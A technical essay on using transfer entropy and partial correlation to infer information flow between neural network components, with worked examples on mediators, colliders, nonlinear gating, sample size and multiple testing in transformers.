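Conditional mutual information, like mutual information, is symmetric, so I(X;Y|Z) always equals I(Y;X|Z). In time series, transfer entropy gets its direction from relating one variable's past to the other's present. In a forward pass, each component has one value per input, so there is only one pair of values to relate. In the toy network, once D is known, A and B each provide 0.5 bits about the other. The analyst draws the arrow from A to B because layer 1 runs before layer 2.

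Mechanistic Validity relies on this when it treats layer order as temporal order in the second formula. Its page on the first formula makes a stronger claim, that when two heads are correlated because they read the same position in the stream, transfer entropy can identify which one informs the other. But the architecture already settles that question. If the heads are in different layers, information can only flow from the earlier layer to the later one. If they are in the same layer, they run in parallel and neither can inform the other during the pass.

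Some of the catalogue's rules for reading scores compare T(X→Y) with T(Y→X). If X is a head in layer 3 and Y is a head in layer 9, T(Y→X) would need a value of Y from before layer 3 ran, and no such value exists. The comparison makes sense only for objects that are present at every step, such as the residual stream at two different token positions. Even then, the architecture often determines which direction is stronger. In models that generate text from left to right, attention reads only from the current and earlier positions, so influence within a pass can't travel from a later position to an earlier one. In a transformer whose attention reads in both directions, or in a recurrent network with connections both ways, the architecture may not determine which direction is stronger.

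If training samples are treated as time steps, each neuron has past values, and transfer entropy can be computed in both directions between layers. Andonie and colleagues distinguish forward causality, from one layer to the next, from backward causality, from deeper layers to earlier ones. The formula that Moldovan and colleagues printed in 2021 measures backward causality, since it uses a neuron in the later layer to predict one in the earlier layer. In their 2024 paper on convolutional networks, they justify the direction of the measure by the order in which the network computes its layers, with the output of one layer as the cause and the input to the next as the effect. The formula, however, relates one training sample to the next and does not use that order.

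## How does partial correlation stand in for transfer entropy?

Each version of transfer entropy described so far is a conditional mutual information. Computing it directly requires comparing inputs that share the same control value, but when the control is a layer's activation vector, almost no two inputs match. Partial correlation avoids this problem by assuming that the variables are linearly related, so a regression can use all the inputs to estimate what the control predicts. If the variables are jointly Gaussian, the partial correlation gives the exact conditional mutual information in bits. Otherwise, partial correlation can be zero when the conditional dependence is strong, or far from zero when there is none.

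### Three ways to compute it

The partial correlation of a source X and a target Y, given a control set Z, is the correlation between two sets of residuals:

r(XY·Z) = corr(X − X̂, Y − Ŷ)

X̂ and Ŷ are the best linear predictions of X and Y from Z, which can contain any number of variables. If Z is a single variable, three ordinary correlations give the same result:

r(XY·Z) = (r_XY − r_XZ · r_YZ) / √[(1 − r_XZ²)(1 − r_YZ²)]

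The numerator takes the correlation between X and Y and subtracts the correlation they would have if they were linearly related only through Z. The denominator rescales the difference to the variation in X and Y that Z does not explain.

The third formula starts from the covariance matrix, which lists how strongly each pair of variables varies together. If P is the inverse of that matrix, then

r(XY·Z) = −P_XY / √(P_XX · P_YY)

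Inverting the covariance matrix once gives the partial correlation of every pair of variables, controlling for all the others. In a neural network, the matrix for a given target should leave out the layers after it, because otherwise they would be controlled for too.

As an example, let X, Z and Y be components in three successive layers, each with a variance of 1:

Z = 0.8X + noise
Y = 0.5Z + 0.4X + noise

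The network is deterministic, so "noise" means everything else in the input that affects Z and Y. X contributes to Y directly with a weight of 0.4 and through Z with a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the correlation of X and Y is 0.80. The correlation of X and Z is also 0.80, and the correlation of Y and Z is 0.82. By the three-variable formula, the partial correlation of X and Y controlling for Z is (0.80 − 0.80 × 0.82) / √(0.36 × 0.3276) = 0.42.

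The other two formulas give the same value. Regressing out Z leaves a variance of 0.36 in X and 0.3276 in Y, with a covariance of 0.144 between the residuals, so the partial correlation is 0.144 / √(0.36 × 0.3276) = 0.42. In the inverse covariance matrix, P_XY is −1.48, P_XX is 3.37 and P_YY is 3.70, which gives 1.48 / √(3.37 × 3.70) = 0.42.

### From correlation to bits

For a Gaussian variable, entropy depends only on variance. (This is differential entropy, the version for continuous variables, written h.) Once Z is known, the entropy of Y is

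h(Y|Z) = ½ log₂[2πe · var(Y|Z)]

where var(Y|Z) is the variance of Y's residual after regressing on Z. Conditional mutual information is the drop in this entropy when X is added to the predictors:

I(X;Y|Z) = h(Y|Z) − h(Y|X,Z) = ½ log₂[var(Y|Z) / var(Y|X,Z)]

Adding X explains a share r² of the variance that Z left in Y, where r is the partial correlation. So var(Y|X,Z) = (1 − r²) · var(Y|Z), and

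I(X;Y|Z) = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

In the example, adding X lowers the residual variance of Y from 0.3276 to 0.27. Both forms of the equation give 0.14 bits. Without the control, the correlation of 0.80 corresponds to 0.74 bits.

Ranking links by the absolute value of their partial correlation r gives the same order as ranking them by Gaussian conditional mutual information, because the information always increases with |r|. The relationship is far from linear, with a partial correlation of 0.1 corresponding to 0.007 bits and one of 0.9 to 1.2 bits. Partial correlation also has a sign, which the conversion to bits discards.

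Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, established the corresponding result for time series. Granger causality is usually measured as the natural logarithm of a ratio of residual variances. The numerator is the variance left after predicting the target from its own past and any other controls, and the denominator is the variance left when the source's past is added as a predictor. For Gaussian variables, Granger causality is exactly twice the transfer entropy in the same units. If X were the source's past and Z the target's past, the example would have a Granger causality of 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and a transfer entropy of 0.097 nats, or 0.14 bits.

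Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) point out in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* that, for Gaussian data, the two linear regressions capture the whole entropy difference, so a more flexible model would find nothing more. But activations need not be Gaussian, and Barnett and colleagues warn that the assumption is hard to check for data with many variables and few samples.

The formula can still come close when the assumption fails, as in the four-prompt toy network, where every component outputs 0 or 1. The formula gives 0.29 bits for A and B, compared with a true value of 0.31. With the question property as the control, it gives 0.5 bits, which happens to be the true value.

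Even for Gaussian variables, a small value does not necessarily mean a weak connection. Suppose X and Z in the example had a correlation of 0.99 instead of 0.80, with the same weights and noise in Y. X would still contribute to Y with a weight of 0.4, but the conditional information would fall from 0.14 to 0.008 bits, because Z would already predict almost everything about Y that X predicts. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) treats this kind of loss as a correlation penalty on both measures.

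### Components that output vectors

An attention head outputs a vector, so its residual has a covariance matrix instead of a single variance. Barnett and colleagues replace the variances with determinants:

I(X;Y|Z) = ½ log₂( |Σ(Y|Z)| / |Σ(Y|X,Z)| )

Σ(Y|Z) is the covariance matrix of the residuals of Y after regressing on Z, and the bars denote its determinant, which measures the volume over which the residuals spread. The transfer entropy also equals −½ Σ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²), where the sum runs over the canonical correlations ρᵢ between the residuals of X and Y. The first canonical correlation is the highest correlation between any weighted sum of X's residuals and any weighted sum of Y's. Each later one is the highest correlation between weighted sums that are uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

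A simpler alternative adds up the residual variances of the entries, but Barrett and colleagues reject it because the result depends on the scale of each entry. Suppose Y has two uncorrelated entries, each with a residual variance of 1, and X reduces the first to 0.25. The determinant formula gives 1 bit, while the sum of variances gives 0.34 bits. Multiplying the first entry by 10 raises the sum's result to 0.98 bits but doesn't change the determinant's. Rotating the vector doesn't change the determinant's result either, which matters for the residual stream because its axes are largely arbitrary.

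### The procedure on a network

The analyst first chooses a set of inputs, which determines the distribution that all later estimates apply to. Each prompt can supply one observation, such as the activations at its last token, or each token can supply one. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) takes one observation per token, treating each neuron's values over successive tokens as a time series and correlating the series between neurons without controlling for other variables.

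Tokens provide more data but are not independent observations. In *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence*, Cliff, Novelli and colleagues (2020) applied standard tests that assume independence to brain recordings. The false positive rate should have been 5 per cent, but it was more than 80 per cent for mutual information and more than 65 per cent for Granger causality. Filtering the series beforehand to remove the dependence between successive values did not reliably help. They instead replace the number of observations with an effective number, computed from how strongly each series correlates with its own earlier values. For example, if each component's correlation with its own value u tokens earlier is 0.9ᵘ, then 1,000 tokens count as only about 105 independent observations.

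Next, the analyst reduces each activation to one number or a few. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used the magnitude of each head's output, which discards its direction. Projecting the output onto a chosen direction keeps the sign but discards all components orthogonal to that direction. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) keeps more of the vector by combining the canonical correlations between two heads into one similarity score. It then thresholds the scores to build a graph of heads, again without controlling for other heads.

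The third step is to choose the controls, usually components in the intervening layers, and regress them out of both source and target. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the same method for a different purpose. It fits two ordinary linear regressions and correlates their residuals. Each observation is a dataset paired with a layer, and the controls include indicators for the observation's layer. "Controlling for layer" there means removing average differences between layers, not holding the activations of an intermediate layer fixed.

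Finally, the analyst correlates the residuals and tests whether the result could be chance. With N independent observations and c control variables, the test statistic is

t = r · √[df / (1 − r²)], where df = N − 2 − c

The degrees of freedom, df, count the observations left over after fitting the controls. For its Granger version, Mechanistic Validity proposes an F-test that compares the target's residual variance with and without the source. When the source and target are single numbers, F equals t², so the two tests always agree. Mechanistic Validity's page on observational causal sensitivity gives a regression-based alternative, which scores a pair by the share of the target's variance that the source explains, with no controls. In the worked example, that score would be 0.64 with a straight-line fit, whereas X explains only 18 per cent of the variance that Z leaves unexplained.

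### How many prompts it takes

Controls quickly use up the degrees of freedom. The example command in Mechanistic Validity's catalogue uses 40 prompts. Suppose three layers of 12 heads lie between the source and the target, and the analyst reduces each head to one number. That makes 36 controls and leaves 40 − 2 − 36 = 2 degrees of freedom.

If there is no link and the data are Gaussian, a partial correlation estimated with 2 degrees of freedom is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. Its magnitude would be at least 0.42, the value in the worked example, 58 per cent of the time. To pass a 5 per cent test, its magnitude would have to exceed 0.95. A fourth layer of controls would give the regression more coefficients than there are prompts, so it would fit every activation exactly and leave no residuals to correlate.

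Mechanistic Validity's random resampling doesn't solve this, because it adds no information about the network. If each resample draws 40 prompts with replacement, it contains only about 25 different prompts on average, fewer than the 36 controls.

*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) describes the same loss of power across the tests used to infer causal graphs from data. A missed dependence removes a true edge from the graph, and a false positive adds a spurious one. In a language model, the simplest remedy is usually more data, because each new prompt needs only one run. With 36 controls, about 80 independent prompts would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.42 in a 5 per cent test. If only a few prompts elicit the behaviour under study, the analyst can instead summarise each control layer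 in a few directions or shrink the regression coefficients towards zero, but both methods leave some of the controls' influence in the residuals.

Keeping the full vectors takes far more data. In *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio*, Barnett and Bossomaier (2012) show that when the true transfer entropy is zero, the estimate from a large sample of size N averages about 0.72d/N bits, where d is the number of extra coefficients needed to include the source. For two series of 0s and 1s with one step of history, d is 2, which gives the 1.4/N bits that complicated the results of Andonie and colleagues. For two heads in GPT-2 small, each of which computes 64 numbers, d is 64 × 64 = 4,096 in a linear model. Even with 10,000 independent prompts, the estimate for two unlinked heads would average about 0.3 bits, twice the value in the worked example. Reducing each head to two directions lowers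 d to 4 and the average to 0.0003 bits.

### Testing thousands of pairs

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers (66 pairs of layers, with 144 pairs of heads each). Even if no links existed, testing each pair at the 5 per cent level would produce about 475 false edges.

For comparison, Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* describes a circuit of 26 heads in the same model that together find the name that should complete a sentence. It calls this the most thoroughly analysed circuit in the field. Even if every pair of its heads were linked, the circuit would have only 325 edges, fewer than the test would produce by chance.

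The strictest common correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false edge below 5 per cent. The threshold for each pair is then about 0.0005 per cent. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.42 at that level with 36 controls takes about 185 prompts instead of 80. With 40 prompts, the estimate would have to exceed 0.99999 to pass. A less strict correction limits the expected share of false edges among those reported.

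Large samples create a different problem, because a significance test may then count nearly every pair of components as linked. Few partial correlations in a real network are exactly zero, since the components all compute from the same input and the regression is only approximate. With 100,000 independent observations, a value of about 0.006 is enough to pass a 5 per cent test. The test doesn't determine how large a partial correlation must be to matter, so the analyst has to decide.

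### Dependence that a straight line misses

Suppose X takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often and Y = X². X determines Y, which is 1 or 4 with equal probability, so their mutual information is 1 bit. But Y is the same for X and −X, so the correlation is zero and the Gaussian formula gives 0 bits.

Multiplication can have the same effect. Let Y = G·X, where G is randomly 1 or −1 and acts as a gate, a signal that changes how X affects Y. The correlation between X and Y is 1 on prompts where G is 1 and −1 on prompts where G is −1. These cancel over all prompts, so the overall correlation is zero, even though X still determines the size of Y, which amounts to 1 bit of information.

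Adding G to the control set leaves the partial correlation at zero, because G has no linear relation to X or Y and regressing it out changes neither. The conditional mutual information rises to 2 bits, because X and G together determine Y. An analyst who knew about the gate could split the prompts by G or correlate Y with the product G·X, but finding such a gate is often the purpose of the study.

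*Signatures of Steerability* also reports a version of partial correlation that replaces values with their ranks. Ranks help when Y keeps rising with X but not in a straight line. They don't help in either of these examples, because Y neither rises nor falls with X overall.

Attention multiplies in this way because a head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, called values, from different token positions. The head computes both the weights and the values from the residual stream, so an earlier component can influence either. If the weights stay fixed, the component's effect through the values is linear. If the component changes where the head attends, its effect depends on the values at that position. When those values are positive as often as negative along the measured direction, the correlation can be zero even though the earlier component controls where the head attends.

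A gated link can still show up in the correlation. Attention weights can't be negative, so gating a source's contribution with them weakens the correlation but doesn't reverse its sign. If G were 0 or 1 with equal probability, X and G·X would have a correlation of 0.71.

Other methods for tracing influence have also needed a separate step for attention. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, introduced attribution graphs, which trace how features in one layer influence those in later layers. The first graphs left out key information about how attention is computed, and a later update added a method for decomposing that computation.

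### A link where there is no dependence

Partial correlation can also be large when X and Y share no information once Z is known. Suppose Z is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and X and Y each equal Z² plus their own independent noise with variance 2. Once Z is fixed, only the noise varies, so the conditional mutual information is zero. But Z² has no linear relation to Z, so regressing on Z removes nothing. The partial correlation between X and Y stays at 0.5, which the Gaussian formula converts to 0.21 bits.

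In a network, this could happen if two heads responded to strong activations of a control head, whether positive or negative. Regressing out the control head would leave their shared response in the residuals, so the two heads would appear to be directly linked.

Partial correlation uses linear regression, which removes only the linear part of what Z predicts about X and Y. The covariance between the residuals is therefore the sum of two terms. The first is the average covariance of X and Y when Z is held fixed, which is what the analyst wants. The second is the covariance between what Z still predicts about X and what it still predicts about Y after the linear fits. This second term disappears if the average of either X or Y given Z is a linear function of Z. For jointly Gaussian variables, both averages are linear, and X and Y are conditionally independent given Z exactly when their partial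 correlation is zero.

Barnett and colleagues write that nonzero Granger causality implies nonzero transfer entropy even for non-Gaussian data. This implication can fail for the same reason when the analyst uses linear regressions. Adding Z² to the control set would fix the example, but in practice the analyst doesn't know which nonlinear terms to include, and each one uses up a degree of freedom. Nonparametric estimators don't assume a particular curve, but they need much more data.

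### When linearity is a fair approximation

A linear approximation is best supported in a transformer's residual stream, because each layer adds to the stream. Szablewski and Masiak tested how well this approximation holds with their linear maps for Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 entries. They fitted the maps on one part of a 250,000-token set and evaluated them on another.

They also replaced the real stream with the linear prediction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. For a worst case to compare against, they set the stream to zero at the same positions. When they replaced 5 positions in each 256-token sequence with predictions from fewer than five layers back, the loss was below 1.2 per cent of that worst case. With predictions from ten layers back, it was 7.1 per cent. A linear map therefore preserves most of what the model uses from the stream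 to predict text, at least over short distances between layers.

Szablewski and Masiak estimate the size of the linearly transported part of the stream from its canonical correlations. For predictions of layer 10, they obtain an effective dimension of 2,198 from one layer back, 1,453 from seven and 1,291 from ten. These numbers are weaker evidence than the replacement test because the formula, (Σρᵢ²)² / Σρᵢ⁴, measures how evenly the correlations are spread, not how strong they are. It would give the full 2,304 even if every canonical correlation were only 0.1.

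One head may also respond nonlinearly to another even when a linear model predicts the stream well. Much of that model's success over short distances may come from information that the stream carries forward unchanged. Szablewski and Masiak say that components compute what they write to the stream through nonlinear steps, including attention and the gating in MLPs. Partial correlation is therefore better justified when the source and target are the same feature at two nearby depths of the stream than when they are two attention heads.

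## What does controlling for the intervening layers remove, and what does it leave?

A partial correlation of zero can go with a strong influence. Take three components in successive layers, each with a variance of 1, where the first reaches the third only through the second:

Z = 0.8X + noise
Y = 0.8Z + noise

X and Y have a correlation of 0.64, which corresponds to 0.38 bits of mutual information. Their partial correlation given Z is zero because 0.64 is exactly the product of the correlation between X and Z and the correlation between Z and Y. Yet intervening to change X would still change Y through Z. Controlling for Z removes the dependence because Z is a mediator that carries all of X's influence on Y.

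Controlling for the intervening layers measures direct transfer, the influence that reaches the target without passing through the control set. Total transfer counts every path, so zero direct transfer doesn't rule out indirect influence. Mechanistic Validity interprets zero transfer entropy alongside high mutual information as a sign of a common cause, and zero Granger causality between two heads of the same circuit as "Parallel computation without interaction". The chain from X through Z to Y produces both patterns when the control includes Z, although X influences Y and the two have no common cause.

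Herzog and colleagues found lower transfer entropy between distant layers of AlexNet than between neighbouring ones. They attributed the difference to conditioning on the layers in between, and Moldovan and colleagues repeat this explanation. If this explanation is right, the low values don't show that AlexNet's late layers depend little on its early ones.

### Direct and total transfer

Mapping a network's wiring requires direct transfer, since an edge should mean that the target receives the source's own output. Total transfer is a better guide to the effect of removing or editing a component. In the chain, removing X would change Y even though direct transfer from X to Y is zero.

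Runge (2015) points out in *Quantifying information transfer and mediation along causal pathways in complex systems* that transfer entropy is zero when another measured variable mediates all of the source's influence on the target. Runge's measure of total transfer controls for the causes of the source instead of the causes of the target, which leaves every path from source to target open. In the chain, where X has no recorded causes, it gives the full 0.38 bits. But it counts only information that first enters the system at the source, and no new information enters a forward pass after the input. The components upstream of X determine X completely, so controlling for all of them would give zero.

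A direct link can also exist without a total effect. In the previous section's example, X contributed to Y directly with a weight of 0.4 and through Z with another 0.4. If the direct weight is −0.4 instead, the contributions cancel and the correlation between X and Y is zero. Controlling for Z reveals the direct link as a partial correlation of −0.24. Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, cite a classic medical example in which a birth control pill may raise the risk of thrombosis directly but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also raises that risk. Transformers may contain such cases too, since Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads and neurons that cancel earlier contributions.

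Subtracting direct from total transfer does not reliably give the amount mediated by Z. Runge uses this difference, I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Z), to describe how a mediator affects an interaction. For the chain, it is 0.38 bits, as expected. For the previous section's original example, it is 0.74 − 0.14 = 0.60 bits, but X and Y share only 0.27 bits if we delete the direct contribution and leave everything else unchanged. When the two paths cancel, the difference is −0.04 bits, which can't be an amount of information that passed through Z.

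In a linear model, subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the mediated effect, so a total of 0.8 and a direct effect of 0.4 leave 0.4 for the mediated path. Nonlinear models are harder because, as Pearl (2013) explains in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, holding variables constant can isolate a direct effect but not an indirect one. To isolate the indirect effect, Pearl keeps the source at its original value and gives the mediator the value it would have had under a different source value. In a network, a researcher can change the source, record the mediator, and insert the recorded value into a run with the original source. Recordings without interventions are enough only under conditions that Pearl sets out.

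### Paths that bypass the control set

Whether information flow counts as direct depends on which variables are controlled for. In a transformer, information from the source can bypass every intervening component through the residual stream, and can bypass an entire token position through attention.

In the prompt "The Louvre is in" from the patching example, the source might be an MLP in layer 3 at the landmark's position, and the target an attention head in layer 9 at the final position. An analyst might control for layers 4 to 8 only at the final position. But the target can attend to the landmark's position and read what the source wrote there, including any changes that layers 4 to 8 made to it. The partial correlation would then include a heavily processed signal as if it were direct transfer.

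| Control set | Paths from source to target that remain open |
|---|---|
| Outputs of layers 4–8 at the final position | The target reads the landmark's position, or a position in between that has already received the information |
| Outputs of layers 4–8 at every position | The target reads the source's own output, which the stream has carried forward |
| Residual stream just before layer 9, at every position | None |

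The second row describes what most people would call a direct connection between the two components. It also requires the most care, because the analyst must control for what the intervening components add to the stream but not for the stream itself. The stream already contains the source's output, so controlling for the stream removes the direct path too.

If the source and target are at the same position in a model with left-to-right attention, controls at that position are enough to cover the mediators, because information that leaves a position can't return to it within the pass. In a model with bidirectional attention, information can travel to another position and back, and controls at a single position would miss that path.

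### When an intervening layer is a collider

So far, controls have removed real influence or failed to remove it. They can also create a link where there is none. Let X and S be independent signals in the residual stream. A component Z in an intermediate layer reads both, but the target Y reads only S:

Z = (X + S)/√2
Y = 0.8S + noise

X has no influence on Y, and their correlation is zero. But Z is a collider, because X and S both determine it. Among prompts with the same value of Z, a higher X goes with a lower S, and therefore a lower Y. The partial correlation of X and Y given Z is −0.69, which corresponds to 0.46 bits, more than the 0.38 bits that X and Y shared in the chain, where X did influence Y.

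Intervening components are usually both mediators and colliders. Each reads a residual stream to which many earlier components have added, so its activation depends on several of them at once. Later components can read its output as well as the signals that went into it. To model both roles, let Y read Z as well as S, with Y = 0.5Z + 0.5S + noise, where Y has a variance of 1. X now has a positive influence on Y only through Z, and the correlation between X and Y is 0.35. Controlling for Z gives a partial correlation of −0.68, rather than the zero expected when X has no direct influence on Y. The apparent direct transfer is 0.45 bits, compared with 0.10 bits before controlling for Z.

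Reducing activations to single numbers makes colliders more common. If X and S write in different directions, a layer's full output vector may keep their contributions separate. Projecting that vector onto one direction adds the contributions together, and controlling for the sum creates a statistical dependence between X and S.

Reid and colleagues suggest discarding any link that appears in the partial correlation but not in the ordinary correlation. This check correctly removes the first false link, where X and Y are uncorrelated, but fails in the second case, because X and Y are correlated through Z. Reid and colleagues note that it also fails when two variables share a common cause and influence a common effect, which is normal in a network whose components all respond to the same prompt. The check can also remove a true direct link when a mediated path cancels it, because the link then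 appears only in the partial correlation.

Fixing Z by intervention would not create the false link, because X and S would no longer determine Z and would remain independent. Ay and Polani's interventional flow from X to Y, with Z fixed this way, is therefore zero in both examples. Schamberg and colleagues treat this flow as a measure of the direct effect when the mediator is held fixed.

Adding S to the control set would block the path from X through S to Y, but it would also make the partial correlation undefined. X equals √2·Z − S, so regressing Z and S out of X leaves no variation to correlate with Y.

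### Choosing the control set

Lizier and Prokopenko left the problem of finding the correct control set to future work. Sun, Taylor and Bollt (2014), in *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy*, offer a procedure for time series. They define causation entropy from a set of variables J to a target I, given a control set K, as

C(J→I|K) = h(Iₜ₊₁ | Kₜ) − h(Iₜ₊₁ | Kₜ, Jₜ)

Causation entropy is the drop in uncertainty about the target's next state from adding J to the conditioning set K. If K contains only the target's own current state, it equals transfer entropy with one step of history.

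Sun and colleagues compared the two on linear systems in which every node receives new Gaussian noise at every step. In a chain or a loop of nodes, transfer entropy is positive only for the links that exist, with no further controls. The measure covers one step, but a node two links away needs two steps to affect the target, so its current state does not contain the noise that reaches the target at the next step. This one-step limit does not exclude indirect influence when a network analyst compares X in layer 3 with Y in layer 9 on the same prompt, because that comparison spans all the layers between them.

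In a branching tree, transfer entropy is positive between some nodes that are not linked. Suppose node 1 drives nodes 2 and 3, node 2 drives node 4, and node 3 drives node 5. With link weights and noise variances of 1, Sun and colleagues' formula gives 0.79 bits for the real link from 2 to 4. It also gives 0.13 bits from 3 to 4, because both carry noise from node 1. In general, every node appears to influence every node one level below it. Controlling for the target's true parent reduces the false values to zero.

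Their procedure finds the parents in two stages:

1. Start with an empty control set. Compute the causation entropy from each candidate to the target, add the candidate with the highest value, and repeat with the enlarged set until no candidate adds information.
2. Go through the selected candidates and remove any that adds nothing once the others are in the control set.

For node 4 in the tree, the first stage adds node 2, and node 3 then provides no further information. The second stage removes any candidate that entered early because it resembled several parents combined, but became redundant once those parents entered.

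On simulated random networks of 200 nodes, with about ten incoming links each, transfer entropy produced more false links as the influence between nodes came to outweigh the noise. The new procedure produced almost none. Controlling for all other nodes at once was correct in theory but became very inaccurate when there were more nodes than samples. Sun and colleagues used only the first stage of their procedure in these simulations because the second made little difference. The number of samples needed grew with the number of links per node, but hardly at all with network size, so the procedure may suit large networks with few links. But a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small can read from all 132 heads in earlier layers through the residual stream, so the procedure would need few samples there only if most of those possible links were negligible.

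The OCSE script of Mechanistic Validity shares its abbreviation with this procedure but, as described, has no stage that builds a control set.

### Which assumptions a forward pass meets

Sun and colleagues prove that a target's direct causes are the smallest set with the highest possible causation entropy. The proof assumes that the system's next state depends only on its current state, by a rule that doesn't change. With layers as time steps, the next state in a forward pass does depend only on the current one, because the residual stream at all positions contains everything that the next layer reads. But the rule changes from layer to layer because each layer has its own weights.

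The theorem also assumes that once the target's direct causes are known, no other variable helps predict it. A forward pass meets this assumption if the candidates include every input to the target from every position, because those inputs determine the target exactly.

The remaining assumption, faithfulness, does not hold. It requires each direct cause to add information about the target even when the control set contains other variables. In a forward pass, the embeddings of the full prompt determine every activation. If they are among the candidates, the first stage selects them, finds that nothing else adds information, and stops. It would return the prompt as the only direct cause of every component.

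Leaving out the embeddings doesn't restore faithfulness. Sun and colleagues give a counterexample in which the target is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins is 1. Neither coin alone provides any information about the target, but together they provide 1 bit. The first stage tests candidates one at a time, so it would stop without adding either coin. Sun and colleagues regard such cases as rare because the coins must be exactly fair, but researchers often balance their prompts on purpose. In the toy network with four equally common prompts, a component that outputs 1 on French statements and English questions would share no information with the French detector alone or the question detector alone, even if it took input from both.

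### Complete and coarse controls

A deterministic network thus poses a dilemma. The residual stream that feeds a target fixes the target's output, so once the analyst controls for all of it, no uncertainty remains. The conditional mutual information between the target and any earlier component is then zero. This is true of a component that the target reads directly, one that reaches it through mediators, and one that has no effect on it at all. (A partial correlation given the full stream may differ from zero if the target is a curved function of the stream, but then it reflects the failure of the linear fit.)

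Complete controls can be useful even in a deterministic system. *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (2008) applies complete transfer entropy to cellular automata, which, like transformers, are deterministic. There, the source is outside the control set and can vary when the controls are fixed, so it can still provide information. In a transformer, the stream that the analyst controls for already includes the source's output. Controlling instead for all the target's other possible causes doesn't help, because they include the embeddings, which determine the source.

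Analysts often avoid the zero that results from controlling for entire layers by controlling for summaries instead, such as one number per head or a few neurons per layer. The measured transfer then includes any influence that passes through those layers but is missing from the summaries. Suppose X reaches Y only through two neurons in the layer between them, Z₁ and Z₂. Each equals 0.6X plus its own noise, and Y = 0.5Z₁ + 0.5Z₂ + noise, with X, Z₁, Z₂ and Y all having variance 1. Controlling for both neurons gives a partial correlation of zero. Controlling for only one gives a partial correlation of 0.33, or 0.08 bits of transfer entropy, which looks like a direct link from X to Y.

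A summary of an intervening component's output can also omit all the information that the component passes on. Suppose half the prompts are French, and a head adds a vector v to the residual stream on French prompts and −v on the rest. If an earlier French detector drives this head and a later component reads the vector's sign, the detector and the later component share 1 bit of information. An analyst who controls only for the magnitude of the head's output would count that whole bit as direct transfer, because the magnitude is the same on every prompt.

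AlexNet, for example, has no connections that skip a layer. For activations on the same image, controlling for a whole intermediate layer would therefore give zero transfer between any two nodes on either side of it. The formula that Herzog and colleagues use controls for at most two intermediate nodes, one per layer, in layers with hundreds of nodes. If they did compare activations on the same image, every positive value between non-adjacent layers came from the intermediate nodes they left out.

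A higher score also doesn't mean a more direct link. In the previous section, raising the correlation between the source and the control to 0.99 reduced the score of a real direct link to 0.008 bits. The purely mediated link scores about ten times as much when only one of its two mediating neurons is controlled for. Adding more controls would eventually reduce both scores to zero, and the scores alone don't show when to stop adding them.

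Schamberg and colleagues describe a measure by Janzing and colleagues that avoids the choice. To compute it, a researcher cuts one connection, feeds the target independent draws from the source's usual distribution, and measures how much the joint distribution changes. Suppose X copies a fair coin in the input and Y copies X. Controlling for the input gives zero bits of information flow from X to Y, because the input fixes X. Cutting the connection from X to Y gives 1 bit. The calculation requires Y's response to combinations of input and source that never occur in the recordings, so the researcher has to run the network with the connection cut.

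## When does a shared input feature look like information transfer?

A language model that completes "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with "Anna" has to detect that Tom's name occurs twice. Suppose an early component writes a signal to the residual stream at the second "Tom", indicating that the name has appeared before. A head in layer 5 and a head in layer 9 both read that signal, and the layer 9 head does not use the layer 5 head's output. If half the prompts in a set repeat a name, the activations of the two heads rise and fall together. This is a fork, so a measure of direct transfer between the heads should give zero, but whether it does depends on the control set.

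*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences containing a repeated name. The circuit includes induction heads, which recognise a token that has occurred before. In path patching experiments, two earlier heads affected the induction heads through the induction heads' keys, the vectors that are compared with a query to determine which tokens a head attends to. The experiments found no significant effect of earlier heads through the induction heads' queries at the repeated name. Heads that respond to the same repetition can therefore be linked through one input and not another, and a correlation between them doesn't show which input links them.

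### The condition for a false edge

Let S be the shared feature, X the layer 5 head, Y the layer 9 head, and Z a component between them that also responds to S and serves as the control. None of the three uses another's output. A false edge appears when S reaches both X and Y and the control set does not carry all of what they share. In a linear model where S has variance 1, the covariance that remains between X and Y after regressing out Z is

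cov(X,Y|Z) = a · b · (1 − q)

where a and b are the weights of S in X and Y, and q is the share of S's variance that Z predicts. The covariance is zero only if S fails to reach one of the heads or if q is 1. If X and Y share several features, the control need not carry every one of them. It is enough for it to carry the whole combination that X takes from them, or the whole combination that Y takes.

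A binary version of the example shows where the false edge comes from. Suppose X, Y and Z each match S on nine prompts out of ten, with independent errors. Among the prompts where Z is 1, a tenth contain no repeated name (S = 0), and on those X and Y are both usually 0. So when Z is 1, Y is 1 on 89 per cent of the prompts where X is 1, but on only 50 per cent of those where X is 0. X helps to identify the prompts where Z does not match S, which gives a conditional mutual information between X and Y given Z of 0.09 bits.

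Matching S on nine prompts out of ten corresponds to a correlation of 0.8, so the linear version is

X = 0.8S + noise
Y = 0.8S + noise
Z = 0.8S + noise

with each variable having variance 1. Every pair has a correlation of 0.64, and the partial correlation of X and Y given Z is (0.64 − 0.64²) / (1 − 0.64²) = 0.39. The Gaussian formula converts this to 0.12 bits. The real direct link in the earlier worked example, where X contributed to Y with a weight of 0.4, had a partial correlation of 0.42 and 0.14 bits.

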